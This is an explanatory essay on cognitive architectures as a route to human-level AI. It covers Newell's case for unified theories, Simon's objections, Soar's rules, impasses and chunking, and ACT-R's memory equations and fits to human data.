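# Cognitive architectures as a route to human-level AI: the case for and the limits of modelling the mind

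## What a cognitive architecture is and why it might lead to human-level AI

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed parts of a mind, usually written as a working computer program. It specifies which memories the mind has, how it chooses what to do next and how it learns. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have built such programs since the 1970s, some to explain how people think and others to make machines that can do what people do. The two best known, Soar and ACT-R, come from families of programs more than forty years old. Some of these researchers have hoped that a good enough architecture, given enough knowledge, would amount to human-level AI, a system that can do the range of mental tasks people can do, including learning new ones.

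Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, defines an architecture as the facets of cognition that stay constant over time and across domains. These include the memory stores and the format of their contents, but not the contents themselves. He compares this to the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture or people. The knowledge, skills and parameter values that a developer adds or the system learns are content rather than architecture.

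Someone who plays chess and also cooks uses the same mind for both. One long-term memory holds the openings and the recipes. One small short-term store holds the position on the board while she plays and the state of the pans while she cooks, and practice improves both skills. Forgetting every recipe and taking up bridge would change the content of her mind but not its architecture.

The word "architecture" comes from computing, where the same hardware can run a payroll or a game. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied it to the mind and added that an architecture never determines behaviour by itself, because what a person does also depends on her goal, the task and what she knows. If the architecture served her goals and knowledge perfectly, an observer could predict her behaviour from those alone and would never notice the architecture. An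 observer can notice it where it falls short, as in slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

It can be hard to tell which of a finished system's abilities come from its architecture and which come from custom work for one application. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, give the example of Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar and has a perceptual system, although Soar itself has none for physical sensors. Publications often leave out the detail needed to separate the two, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos credited every ability to the architecture. An impressive demonstration is therefore weaker evidence for the underlying theory than it looks.

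### Memories, rules and the cognitive cycle

Most architectures separate a small, fast-changing store from large, slow-changing ones. Working memory, the small store, holds what the system is dealing with now (the water is boiling, the sauce is on the heat, dinner is at eight). Declarative memory is the long-term store of facts (dried pasta takes ten minutes) and past events (the sauce burnt last time). Procedural memory is the long-term store of how to do things.

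Procedural memory often consists of production rules, which are if-then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory. For example, a rule might be "if the goal is to cook some food, the food needs boiling water, and the water in the pot is boiling, then put the food in the pot." "Some food" is a variable, so this one rule covers pasta, rice and eggs.

The system repeats a cognitive cycle, which Langley describes as alternating between recognising and acting. It compares its long-term rules with working memory to find those that match. Several may match at once, such as the rule about the pot and another about stirring the sauce, so a conflict-resolution procedure selects among them. The selected rule then acts on either the outside world or working memory. If the pasta goes in, working memory now contains that fact, and a rule about setting a timer can match on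 the next cycle. Chaining rules in this way produces long stretches of behaviour that no single rule describes. In people, the basic operations take roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, so five seconds of thought would contain 50 to 100 of them.

Early architectures kept all their long-term knowledge in production rules. Rules suited skills but were awkward for representing facts, and ACT, the ancestor of ACT-R, had a separate declarative memory from its first versions. Builders also found ways for a program to write new rules from its own experience, which Langley counts among the field's clear successes.

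### Symbolic, neural and hybrid designs

Production rules belong to the symbolic family of designs, which represent things with discrete symbols and change those symbols by explicit instructions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos judge such systems strong at planning and reasoning, but weaker at perception and at coping with a changing environment. Neural designs, which they call "emergent", spread knowledge over the connections between many simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of those connections. Hybrid designs combine the two. CLARION, for example, uses condition-action rules for explicit knowledge and neural networks for implicit knowledge. Symbolic architectures peaked from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and most new architectures since 2000 have been hybrids.

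In reinforcement learning, a method from the wider field of AI, a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the system changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. An architecture can use reinforcement learning for one narrow job, as Soar does when it adjusts numbers that help it choose between actions, or a builder can train a whole system with it.

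A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They do not write production rules for it or divide its knowledge into declarative and procedural stores, so any organisation of that kind comes from training.

### Newell's complaint and his proposal

The case for building whole minds goes back to Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. At a symposium on experimental psychology, he had to comment on the other speakers' papers, which he found excellent but worrying. In the resulting essay, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) complained that psychology was collecting findings that did not fit together into a whole.

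In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were then studying, from visual illusions to how people can tell the number of dots in a small group without counting. He added 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory or two. Another thirty years at this rate might add a hundred phenomena and forty questions. Newell could not see how this would produce a science of the mind, because the old questions never got settled and matters, he wrote, "simply become muddier and muddier".

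One of Newell's examples is about listening. A person who hears three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three in the right finds it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, a new article in *Science* proposed that the difference came from how long each item had to stay in short-term memory. Newell took no view on whether this explanation was right, but he was confident that the article would not end the argument.

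Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by quite different methods, so an experimenter who averages over methods may find a regularity that is not there. If each person learns an item all at once, but at different moments, the average is a smooth learning curve that matches no individual's learning. Theorists had a related problem, which Newell traced to the lack of a control structure, the part of a model that determines which mental operation comes next. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's precise and justly famous 1968 model of memory had no control structure, so they had to make a separate model for each task. When a theory lacks a control structure, a critic can always suggest another way the subject might have done the experiment.

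Newell suggested three solutions. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task themselves. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could keep their many small experiments and write a single program that could take the instructions for each one and perform it. He knew of only one candidate for the control structure, a system of production rules. A single program that performs many tasks with a fixed control structure is already close to a cognitive architecture.

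Newell made the full proposal in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where he called for theories that cover perception, thought and action together. Gunzelmann, in *Unified Theories of Cognition: Newell's Vision after 25 Years*, quotes his reason: "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell used Soar as his worked example and applied it to typing, memory, logic puzzles, sentence comprehension and a stage in children's development. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), he concedes that these treatments vary in depth and adequacy, and he presents Soar as one candidate among several that the field would need.

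In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Cooper and Shallice argued that Newell had no adequate answer to the problems of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. They also raised a newer problem, which they called irrelevant specification. To make a program run, researchers must specify many details, including some that the theory doesn't cover, so it is unclear which details a successful run supports. Cooper and Shallice still thought unified theories were possible. At the anniversary symposium that Gunzelmann organised, Marieke van Vugt reported that few researchers outside the community had adopted such theories and that some called them unfalsifiable. Gunzelmann himself complained that researchers now used unified theories to explain isolated phenomena, much the same practice that Newell had originally objected to.

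### Simon's smaller theories

Herbert Simon, who had worked with Newell on some of the earliest AI programs, agreed with him that a theory of thinking should be a program. If a program does a task, its processes are at least sufficient for that task. But in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) disagreed with colleagues who wanted unified models. He preferred "models of middle range", each covering one broad kind of activity. The General Problem Solver accounted for problem solving, and a program named EPAM accounted for verbal learning. He argued that such models already organise large bodies of data around the mechanisms that produce the data, whether or not the models are comprehensive.

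A small calculation in the same paper illustrates how far a modest theory can go. Short-term memory keeps its contents for about 2,000 milliseconds unless the person rehearses them. Fetching a familiar word or phrase (a "chunk") from long-term memory takes about 300 milliseconds, and pronouncing a syllable takes about 80. The longest list a person can hold is then the longest one she can rehearse before it fades:

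2,000 = 300C + 80S

Here C is the number of chunks and S the number of syllables. The equation gives a little over five words for one-syllable words and fewer than four for three-syllable words. Separate experiments had already supplied all three constants, so the equation makes a prediction that could fail.

It does not explain why a person would rehearse a list, or what she would do with it afterwards. That may not matter much to a psychologist, but someone who wants to build a mind eventually has to connect memory to goals and actions, and a collection of good middle-range programs does not include those connections. The disagreement is about whether researchers can understand the parts well before connecting them, or need the connections to understand the parts properly.

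### The argument for the route

Newell's reasons for unified theories were mostly reasons about psychology. As a route to human-level AI, the argument needs these steps:

1. Human minds are the one known example of general intelligence.
2. Their abilities depend on parts working together.
3. Researchers can find a correct account of those parts and program it.
4. Builders can then add the knowledge the program lacks, or the program can learn it.

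If every step in this argument holds, the finished program has human-level intelligence. Each step is at least partly empirical, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

When Newell wrote, people were the only known example of general intelligence. Their existence proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that a machine has to work the way people do. This objection is part of the wider dispute over whether human-level AI needs a designed mind.

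The claim that the mind depends on its parts working together is empirical and has considerable support. Newell and colleagues point out that every complete human performance, however simple, draws on most of the functions that psychologists study one at a time, from perception and memory retrieval to decision and movement. This shows that the parts all contribute, but it does not show whether their particular arrangement is what makes people so versatile.

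Programming a correct account of the mind involves two claims. The first is that thinking is a kind of computation. Researchers in this tradition mostly take this as a starting assumption, and find it plausible because computers, like minds, produce an unlimited variety of behaviour from a fixed structure. The second is that researchers can discover which computation it is, which is a difficult empirical problem. Newell compared it to working out a computer's machine language from the output of running programs, without seeing any code. Almost any control structure can be programmed to carry out almost any method, but control structures differ in the time and memory they need to do so. Researchers therefore need evidence from a large and varied set of tasks to tell them apart.

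Langley treats it as an open empirical question whether the abilities that architectures still lack call for more knowledge or for changes to the architecture. His example is a very short story in which John, who wants a raise, tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers recognise the blackmail at once. A traditional architecture can represent every fact in the story, but its rules apply only when all their conditions match, and the story leaves most of those conditions unstated. Readers fill them in with plausible guesses. Langley suspects that an architecture would need some form of partial matching to do the same, which would be a change to the architecture. Whenever an ability requires such a change, the account of the architecture's parts was incomplete, and its builders have to revise it before adding more knowledge.

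### Matching behaviour and matching capability

"Modelling the mind" can mean matching human behaviour, including people's delays and mistakes, or matching human capability, which is being able to do what people can do, by any method.

A pocket calculator multiplies 17 by 638 instantly, but it is useless as a model of a person doing the sum in her head. Donald Dansereau wrote a thesis in 1969 on this kind of mental arithmetic. According to Newell, Dansereau simulated the steps a person goes through. He measured quantities such as the time to move a number in or out of memory in separate small experiments, so that he could not simply adjust them until the simulation fitted. His program succeeded as a model to the extent that it was slow where people are slow, which would be a flaw in a calculator.

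Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive Architectures*, hold that the two goals do not conflict, since psychology and AI have long borrowed from each other. Still, most projects emphasise one goal over the other. Most publications on ACT-R report how closely its models fit human reaction times and error rates, while work on Soar has focused more on what its agents can do. Evidence of success at one goal is not automatically evidence of success at the other. A close fit to response times in one laboratory task is not a sign of broad ability, and an agent that performs well in a flight simulator may use steps that no human pilot does.

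Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that there were around three hundred cognitive architectures. They surveyed 84, including only those that had been implemented and had at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. Of these, 49 were still under development at the time, meaning that they had a publication, website update or code change within the past year. The two researchers also gathered more than 900 practical projects. They left out deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because they thought it did not yet amount to a unified model of intelligence, though they expected it to play some part in future architectures. Only a few projects, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly aimed at general intelligence. Many of the others dealt with a single aspect of the mind, such as attention or emotion, and a few were built for one task, such as inspecting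 surfaces or composing music.

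## Soar: general problem solving from rules

Soar was Allen Newell's attempt to build the fixed control structure he had called for in 1973. He started the project at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s with two younger computer scientists, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls that he was about to take a job at Berkeley when Newell suggested he join. When he and Laird left Pittsburgh a year later, Newell told them that staying was in the national interest. The three wanted one program that could work on many tasks, using whatever method its knowledge allowed.

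### States and operators

Soar treats a task as a search through a problem space, which is a set of states together with the operators that lead from one state to another. Suppose someone with a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a river needs exactly 1 litre of water, and neither jug has markings. A state is the amount of water in each jug. The operators are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The shortest solution takes four moves: filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one, filling the small jug again, and pouring from it until the large one is full. The large jug already holds 3 litres before the last pour, so it takes only 2 more and leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

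Many production systems pick one matching rule on each cycle and carry it out. In Soar, all the matching rules act in parallel, and the system chooses between operators instead. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that an ordinary rule combines three kinds of knowledge that Soar puts in separate rules. A proposal rule specifies when an operator is possible ("if a jug is not full, propose filling it"). An evaluation rule specifies whether the operator is a good idea ("reject emptying a jug that you have just filled"). An application rule specifies what the operator does ("if filling a jug is the selected operator, set its contents to its capacity"). A programmer can therefore add advice about when to fill a jug without rewriting the rule for filling it.

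Each cycle begins with input from the sensors and from long-term memory. Rules then fire in waves, proposing and evaluating operators, until no new rules match. The evaluations are preferences, which can rank one operator above another, mark one as best or worst, reject one, or assign one a numeric value. A fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to select one operator. Application rules carry it out, and any commands go to the motors. A proposal lasts only while its conditions hold, so if a rule proposes that a robot move forward while the path is clear, the proposal disappears when an obstacle comes into range.

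### Impasses and substates

Often the rules do not determine what to do next. They may propose no operator, or several with no basis for choosing between them, or the system may select an operator that no rule can carry out. Many AI programs would stop at this point or choose at random. Soar treats the situation as an impasse and creates a substate, a new workspace linked to the original state. There it proposes, evaluates and selects operators as before, but now to resolve the impasse.

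A robot that has to reach another room, for example, may have several doors available and no rule that ranks them. In the substate it can simulate going through each door and compare the results. If its task is to fetch something, it may have no rule that performs "fetch" directly, so in the substate it selects smaller operators such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Soar is planning in the first case and breaking a task into parts in the second, and it has no special module for either. The search method it uses depends on the knowledge it has for judging states.

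A substate can reach its own impasse, so substates can nest several levels deep. The system still responds to changes in the world while it works through them. If it is deciding which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, only one proposal remains and the deliberation ends. Deliberation takes time, though, so an agent with a deadline can track the time and settle for a poor or even random choice.

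### One problem, solved twice

The water-jug puzzle shows what the system gains from an impasse. To keep the count short, start halfway through, with 3 litres in the large jug and none in the small one. Two correct moves remain. Assume that the agent has rules for what each operator does but none for which is better, and that it looks at most two moves ahead. Count one decision for each move it selects, real or imagined. (An actual Soar program also makes some bookkeeping decisions, which this count leaves out.)

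The rules propose four operators: fill the large jug, fill the small jug, empty the large jug, and pour the large jug into the small one. Nothing ranks them, so the system reaches an impasse and creates a substate. There it simulates filling the large jug and then each of the three moves that could follow, which takes four decisions, but none of the moves leaves 1 litre. It then simulates filling the small jug and the four moves that could follow, which takes five more decisions. The last of these moves, pouring the small jug into the large one, leaves exactly 1 litre. The system now prefers to fill the small jug, so the impasse ends and it makes the two real moves, bringing the total to 11 decisions.

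Whenever a substate produces a result, a process called chunking traces back through the rules that led to it and finds which facts about the original situation they depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In this case chunking produces two rules:

1. If the goal is 1 litre, the 5-litre jug holds 3 litres and the 3-litre jug is empty, prefer filling the small jug.
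2. If the goal is 1 litre, the 5-litre jug holds 3 litres and the 3-litre jug is full, prefer pouring the small jug into the large one.

The agent learns the rule about pouring while it is still simulating moves and adds it to procedural memory straight away, so the second real move causes no impasse. When the agent meets the same problem again, both rules match in turn and it needs two decisions instead of 11. The rules also help with the full puzzle, because its shortest solution passes through the same two states.

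The new rules leave out whatever the reasoning did not use, such as the colour of the jugs. But if the reasoning tested exact amounts, the rules do too, and they do not help with jugs of 7 and 9 litres. Laird describes the current version of chunking as correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. This does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true, so an agent that is wrong about the size of a jug can learn a rule that makes it repeat its mistake faster. Chunking also requires the substate's decisions to come out the same way every time, so Soar does not use it on choices that rest on numeric preferences.

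According to Rosenbloom, chunking grew out of an attempt to model the power law of practice, the finding that people get faster at a task as they repeat it, but by less and less each time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which applies ideas from Soar to agents built around a language model, describes chunking as Soar's most remarkable form of learning, because the program in effect updates its own source code.

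### Facts, episodes and rewards

Soar's builders first tried to use chunking to store facts as well. Rosenbloom calls this technique "data chunking" and was surprised that it needed no new mechanism. Separate declarative memories eventually replaced it, so remembering facts required a change to the architecture as well as more knowledge.

An agent retrieves a fact from semantic memory by putting a partial description in working memory, such as "a room with a bin in it", and gets back the best match. Facts are easier to retrieve if they have been used recently or often, or if they are linked to what is in working memory. Someone in a canoe, for example, is more likely to think of a river bank than a financial one. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of working memory after every decision, so the agent can find the last time it saw an object and replay what happened next.

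Laird gives an example that uses nearly all of this at once, in which the task is to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. James Boggs wrote a Soar agent that does this. It rotates an image of the word in a separate visual system, recognises "MOM", looks up its mother's sister in semantic memory, and searches episodic memory for the last time it saw her.

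Reinforcement learning adjusts the numeric preferences. Each operator has a value Q, which estimates the future reward from choosing it in a given situation. After the operator has acted, the system updates the value:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, Q′ is the value of the next operator selected, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that reaching 1 litre earns a reward of 1, all values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After one success, the final pour has a value of 0.5. After two, it has a value of 0.75, and filling the small jug has a value of 0.225, because the pour that follows it already had a value of 0.5 from the first success. With more practice, earlier moves gain value too.

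These numbers matter only when the other preferences leave the choice open. A rule that rejects driving into a wall therefore applies from the start, whatever the robot has learned about reward, and Laird argues that this makes learning faster and less dangerous. The rules protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated and wrote a rule for. Still, people can read such rules and have begun to analyse them mathematically. Soar's bibliography, *Publications*, includes a 2026 framework for translating Soar models into PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to violate a stated requirement. Programmers also write the rules that set the rewards, although one experimental version derived rewards from appraisal, the evaluation of events against one's goals.

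### Simulated pilots and a teachable robot

The largest Soar agents fly military aircraft in simulation. TacAir-Soar, begun in 1992, flies planes, and its sister program, RWA-Soar, flies helicopters. Their main public test was the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all of the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, about 700 flights in total. The simulated pilots carried out layered plans, tracked the situation around them, talked to people and to other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in mid-flight.

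According to Laird, the two programs together could fly every type of US tactical air mission. The current version of TacAir-Soar, which is later than the one that flew in 1997, has more than 8,000 rules. The exercise is good evidence that thousands of rules can work together in real time on a complicated job, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because programmers supplied the expertise and expertise in air combat is of little use for anything else.

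Rosie, another agent built in Soar, takes nearly the opposite approach and learns tasks from a teacher. Its builders call this interactive task learning. A person explains a new task in simple English while she and the robot look at the same objects, and Rosie generalises from a single lesson. It stores a description of the task in semantic memory and at first follows it step by step. With practice, chunking turns the steps into rules.

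Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including noughts and crosses, Sudoku, solitaire games and river-crossing problems. The teacher has to explain the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure and what any special terms, such as "captured", mean in that game. On mobile robots and in simulated buildings, Rosie has also learned to make deliveries, tidy rooms and patrol, raising the alarm if there is a simulated fire.

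An agent that learns 60 games is closer to what people mean by general intelligence than one that flies planes very well. Like people, Rosie can also learn from a single lesson, which most machine learning did not do when Rosie's builders began in 2011. But the games are small and have clear rules, and Rosie understands only a restricted form of English. It also starts with a good deal of knowledge about language and how to be taught, which its builders had to provide.

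### The cost of learned rules

Chunking reduces the number of decisions Soar has to make, but every new rule adds work to each decision, because Soar has to compare the rule with the contents of working memory. Variables make this comparison slow. If a rule has five conditions and ten objects could fit each of them, Soar may have to consider 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations to find out whether the rule applies.

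In 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom pointed out that matching a learned rule can take more time than the rule saves. In the water-jug example, chunking cut 11 decisions to two. If the new rules made each decision ten times slower, those two decisions would take as long as 20 of the old ones, and the agent would solve the problem more slowly than it did before learning.

Robert Doorenbos later replied with systems that held 100,000 learned rules. His reply mainly addresses the problem of having many rules that are each quick to match, which is different from the problem of a single rule that is very slow to match. Laird reports that Soar now completes a decision within about 50 milliseconds, even with millions of items in its long-term memories, which he considers fast enough for real-time behaviour. He also cites tests in which the gains from chunking far exceeded the overhead of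 producing the rules. These are the builders' own measurements, and matching still slows down significantly as working memory grows, which is why Soar has to keep its facts in a separate store.

### Knowledge written by hand

Giving Soar knowledge has proved harder than making it run fast. Chunking can only speed up what an agent is already able to work out. The agent with the jugs learned which moves to prefer, but a programmer had already told it what a jug is, what pouring does and which moves exist. Semantic memory has no automatic learning, so an agent has to store each fact deliberately or start with a database someone else compiled. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items, yet the largest agents run on thousands of rules, so the difficulty is in producing knowledge rather than storing it. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computation eventually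 outperform hand-coded knowledge, applies directly to this kind of work.

After 40 years on the project, Laird graded Soar on 15 abilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs, several of them from Newell's 1990 list. He gave it eight passes, including for acting in real time, pursuing goals and reasoning about the past and future. Five abilities got a "partial": language, learning from experience, life in a social community, reasoning about its own reasoning, and emotion. Soar failed on having a sense of self and on common sense. Newell had given it a "yes" for learning in 1990, but Laird lowered this to "partial" because agents do not learn new tasks from scratch and their builders have to design them with learning in mind.

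He writes that an optimist would call this more than halfway, but to him "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". One explanation he offers is that researchers demonstrate an ability on a few tasks and then credit the architecture with that ability in general. Judged more harshly, he says, many of his passes should be partials. This admission is notable because most evidence for cognitive architectures consists of such demonstrations. His other explanation, which he feels more strongly, is that Soar cannot bootstrap itself from the architecture and a little innate knowledge into a capable agent. Even Rosie does not get far without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts by itself.

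It is still unclear whether Soar's shortcomings come from its architecture or from the knowledge people have given it. Laird leaves open whether it struggles with common sense because it lacks innate knowledge, because its memories and learning are unsuited to this kind of knowledge, or both. If Soar lacked only knowledge, supplying enough from outside should fix the problem.

Rosenbloom later built another architecture, Sigma, and has tried for years to give it a form of chunking, so far without success. Both men have spent most of their careers on this approach and neither has given it up, which makes their doubts more persuasive than an outsider's.

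### Language models as a source of knowledge

Language models learn much everyday knowledge from text, and Soar's researchers have tried to use it since the early 2020s. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts. James Kirk and colleagues used a language model as an outside source of knowledge, and analysed, repaired and selected its answers to fit the agent's situation. Robert Wray and colleagues used one to translate a puzzle from ordinary language into a partly formal problem space. In 2023, Laird and others proposed training a similar neural network on the agent's own experience and adding it to Soar as a new memory. Yuan and colleagues judged that most of this work was still conceptual, with only preliminary experiments.

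NL2GenSym uses a language model to write Soar's rules. One copy of the model, the generator, reads a puzzle in ordinary language and writes a set of rules, which Soar runs. A second copy, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the generator tries again. Both can consult a library of Soar's syntax and sample rules, which also stores the most successful programs so far. The library starts with one complete, working program that a person wrote.

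Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 100 water-jug problems, 20 of which had three jugs. A set of rules failed if it had not reached the goal after 500,000 decisions. The shortest possible solutions averaged about eight decisions, counting the initial state as one.

| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decisions when solved |
|---|---|---|
| A person (basic rules) | 84% | 27,019 |
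| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, shown one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14.06 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 15.81 |

The language models, which dated from early 2025, solved nothing without an example, though newer ones may do better. Feedback from running the rules seems to have mattered most, because removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23%, more than removing either part of the library did. Some of the strategies that emerged were sensible, such as never returning to a state already visited.

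The thousandfold drop in decisions is less impressive than it looks. The hand-written rules were deliberately basic and averaged 86 decisions even on puzzles that need only five. A Soar program that plans ahead and learns by chunking would be a fairer comparison. NL2GenSym also refined its rules on the same puzzle it was then measured on, so the low figures show the benefit of practice, as the second attempt did in the worked example above. Its higher success rate came entirely from the hardest two-jug problems, of which it solved 77% to 87%, compared with 47% for the hand-written rules. On the other 70 problems, the hand-written rules never failed, while NL2GenSym failed on five with Qwen-Max and seven with Gemini.

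Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that water-jug problems are much tidier than real tasks, that the repeated rewriting is expensive, and that a new round does not always improve the rules. Their results suggest that a language model can do much of the work of writing rules for a well-defined problem. But Laird's main complaint was that agents lack common sense and cannot get started by themselves, and water-jug problems require very little of either ability.

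## ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition: fitting human memory and the brain

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, built ACT-R to match human behaviour, whereas Soar's builders mainly wanted capable agents. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace it back to a 1973 model of human memory. Anderson added production rules, an idea he took from Newell, in 1976, and the first version called ACT-R appeared in 1993. Ritter and colleagues think memory is still what it models best.

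### Modules, buffers and rules

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that work at the same time. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe a visual module that identifies objects, a manual module that controls the hands, a declarative module that retrieves facts, and a goal module that keeps track of what the person is trying to do. Each module has at least one buffer, which can hold a single "chunk", ACT-R's word for one unit of declarative knowledge. (Soar's chunking, which produces rules, is something else.)

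Production rules respond only to what is in the buffers. The visual module may be processing the whole scene, but the rules can access only the object the person is attending to. The declarative module searches many memories in parallel but passes on only one.

On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, ACT-R selects one rule, whereas Soar selects one operator. If several of ACT-R's rules match, it compares their utilities. In the 2004 version, the utility of a rule was

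U = PG − C

where P is the probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, with value and cost both measured in seconds. Suppose a child has to work out 6 × 7. She can try to remember the answer, which takes 1 second and works 60% of the time, or add up sixes, which takes 3 seconds and works 90% of the time. If the goal is worth 20 seconds to her, remembering has a utility of 11 and adding has a utility of 15, so she adds. If it is worth only 5, remembering wins by 2 to 1.5. ACT-R also adds some random noise, so the better rule does not win every time. Later versions learn utilities directly from rewards, much as Soar adjusts its numeric preferences.

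ACT-R can also form new rules. At first the child needs one rule to retrieve the product from memory and another to use it. With practice, knowledge compilation merges the two rules and the fact into a single rule that gives 42 for 6 × 7. This saves a retrieval and a cycle.

Because each step has a duration, a model of a task predicts how long the task will take. Shifting attention to an object and identifying it, for example, takes 185 milliseconds in the simpler version of the visual module. The time to retrieve a fact varies much more, and most of ACT-R's mathematics deals with it.

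### How a memory gains and loses strength

Every chunk in declarative memory has an activation, a number that determines how quickly and how reliably ACT-R can retrieve it. The main part of this number, base-level activation, depends on when the person has encountered the fact before:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here t is the time in seconds since one encounter, and the sum runs over all the encounters. The decay rate d is usually 0.5, so each encounter contributes one divided by the square root of its age. Retrieval then takes

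T = F·e^−A

where A is the total activation and F is a scaling factor. Suppose that F is 1 and that nothing but base-level activation matters. A person has met someone's name 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three encounters contribute 0.316, 0.1 and 0.032, which add up to 0.448. The logarithm of 0.448 is −0.80, and retrieval takes 2.2 seconds. The table shows the effect of hearing the name once more, and of then waiting an hour.

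| Encounters | Activation | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago | −0.80 | 2.2 seconds |
| The same three, plus one 1 second ago | 0.37 | 0.7 seconds |
| The first three, an hour later | −3.04 | 20.9 seconds |
| All four, an hour later | −2.74 | 15.5 seconds |

A fourth encounter cuts the retrieval time by more than two thirds at first, but by only a quarter an hour later, when all four encounters are about equally old and contribute about equally. Practice therefore speeds up retrieval roughly as the power law of practice describes. Forgetting is fast at first and then slow. If a person has met a fact only once, each doubling of the memory's age lowers its activation by 0.35, whether from one minute to two or from one year to two.

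The equation contradicts the well-known finding that people remember material better in the long run if they spread out their study rather than doing it all at once. With a fixed decay rate, moving one of two study sessions further back in time can only lower the memory's final activation. Philip Pavlik and Anderson corrected this in 2005 by letting the decay rate for each encounter depend on how active the memory was at the time, so that studying a fact while it is still fresh has less lasting benefit.

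Context adds to the base level. The full equation is

A = B + Σ W·S + noise

where W is the attention that each item in the current goal receives and S is the strength of the link between that item and the fact. If the context adds 0.5 to the name in the example, the retrieval time falls from 2.2 seconds to about 1.4. The links from an item get weaker as it acquires more of them, which is ACT-R's explanation of the fan effect: people take longer to recognise a fact about someone if they have learned many other facts about the same person.

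Finally, ACT-R retrieves a chunk only if its activation is above a threshold, τ. Because of the noise, this is a matter of probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

ACT-R retrieves a chunk half the time when its activation equals the threshold, and the amount of noise, s, determines how sharply the probability of retrieval changes above and below that point.

Anderson's reason for choosing an equation of this shape came from rational analysis, which assumes that the mind does its job about as well as possible and favours the mechanism that would perform best. Ritter and colleagues describe it as his answer to a "black box" problem, in which researchers have to infer mental mechanisms from behaviour that many mechanisms could produce. On this view, memory should supply the facts that a person is about to need. In 1991, Anderson and Lael Schooler found that a word was more likely to reappear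 in sources such as newspaper headlines if it had appeared there recently or often, and that the curves resembled those of human memory. Activation can then stand for the logarithm of the odds that the person will need a fact now. In the first row of the table, those odds are about 0.45 to 1.

### Doing two things at once

ACT-R fits the results of an experiment by Eric Schumacher and colleagues (1997) well, which Anderson and colleagues describe in detail. Participants learned two easy tasks. In one, they saw a mark on the left, in the middle or on the right of a screen and pressed the matching key. In the other, they heard a low, middle or high tone and said which it was. After practising each task separately, they took an average of 279 milliseconds on the first and 445 on the second. They then did both tasks together, with the mark and the tone appearing at the same moment, and were hardly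 any slower, at 283 and 456 milliseconds.

This is compatible with an architecture that can apply only one rule at a time, because in the ACT-R model by Michael Byrne and Anderson, the two tasks rarely need a rule at the same moment. Detecting the position of the mark takes 50 milliseconds, and the rule that requests the key press takes the next 50. Detecting a tone takes longer, so the rule for speaking is needed only after the first rule has finished. The hand and the voice then work in parallel. The model predicts a very small slowdown, because the timings vary and both tasks occasionally need a rule at once.

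In a second set of experiments, reported in *Working Memory*, Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996) had people hold a string of digits in mind while solving an equation, then recall the digits. More digits or a harder equation made people slower or less accurate on both tasks, and most of their errors came from retrieving the wrong item. ACT-R fits these results by assuming total attention, W, is limited. Each extra item takes a share, so the context helps less in retrieving each fact.

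Neither experiment needed the whole architecture. Dario Salvucci's model of driving, which Ritter and colleagues describe, demonstrates its value better. Salvucci wrote rules and facts about lanes, other cars and turning, and connected ACT-R to a car simulator. He could then add knowledge about dialling a phone and predict how dialling would affect the driving, which separate models of the two tasks could not have done.

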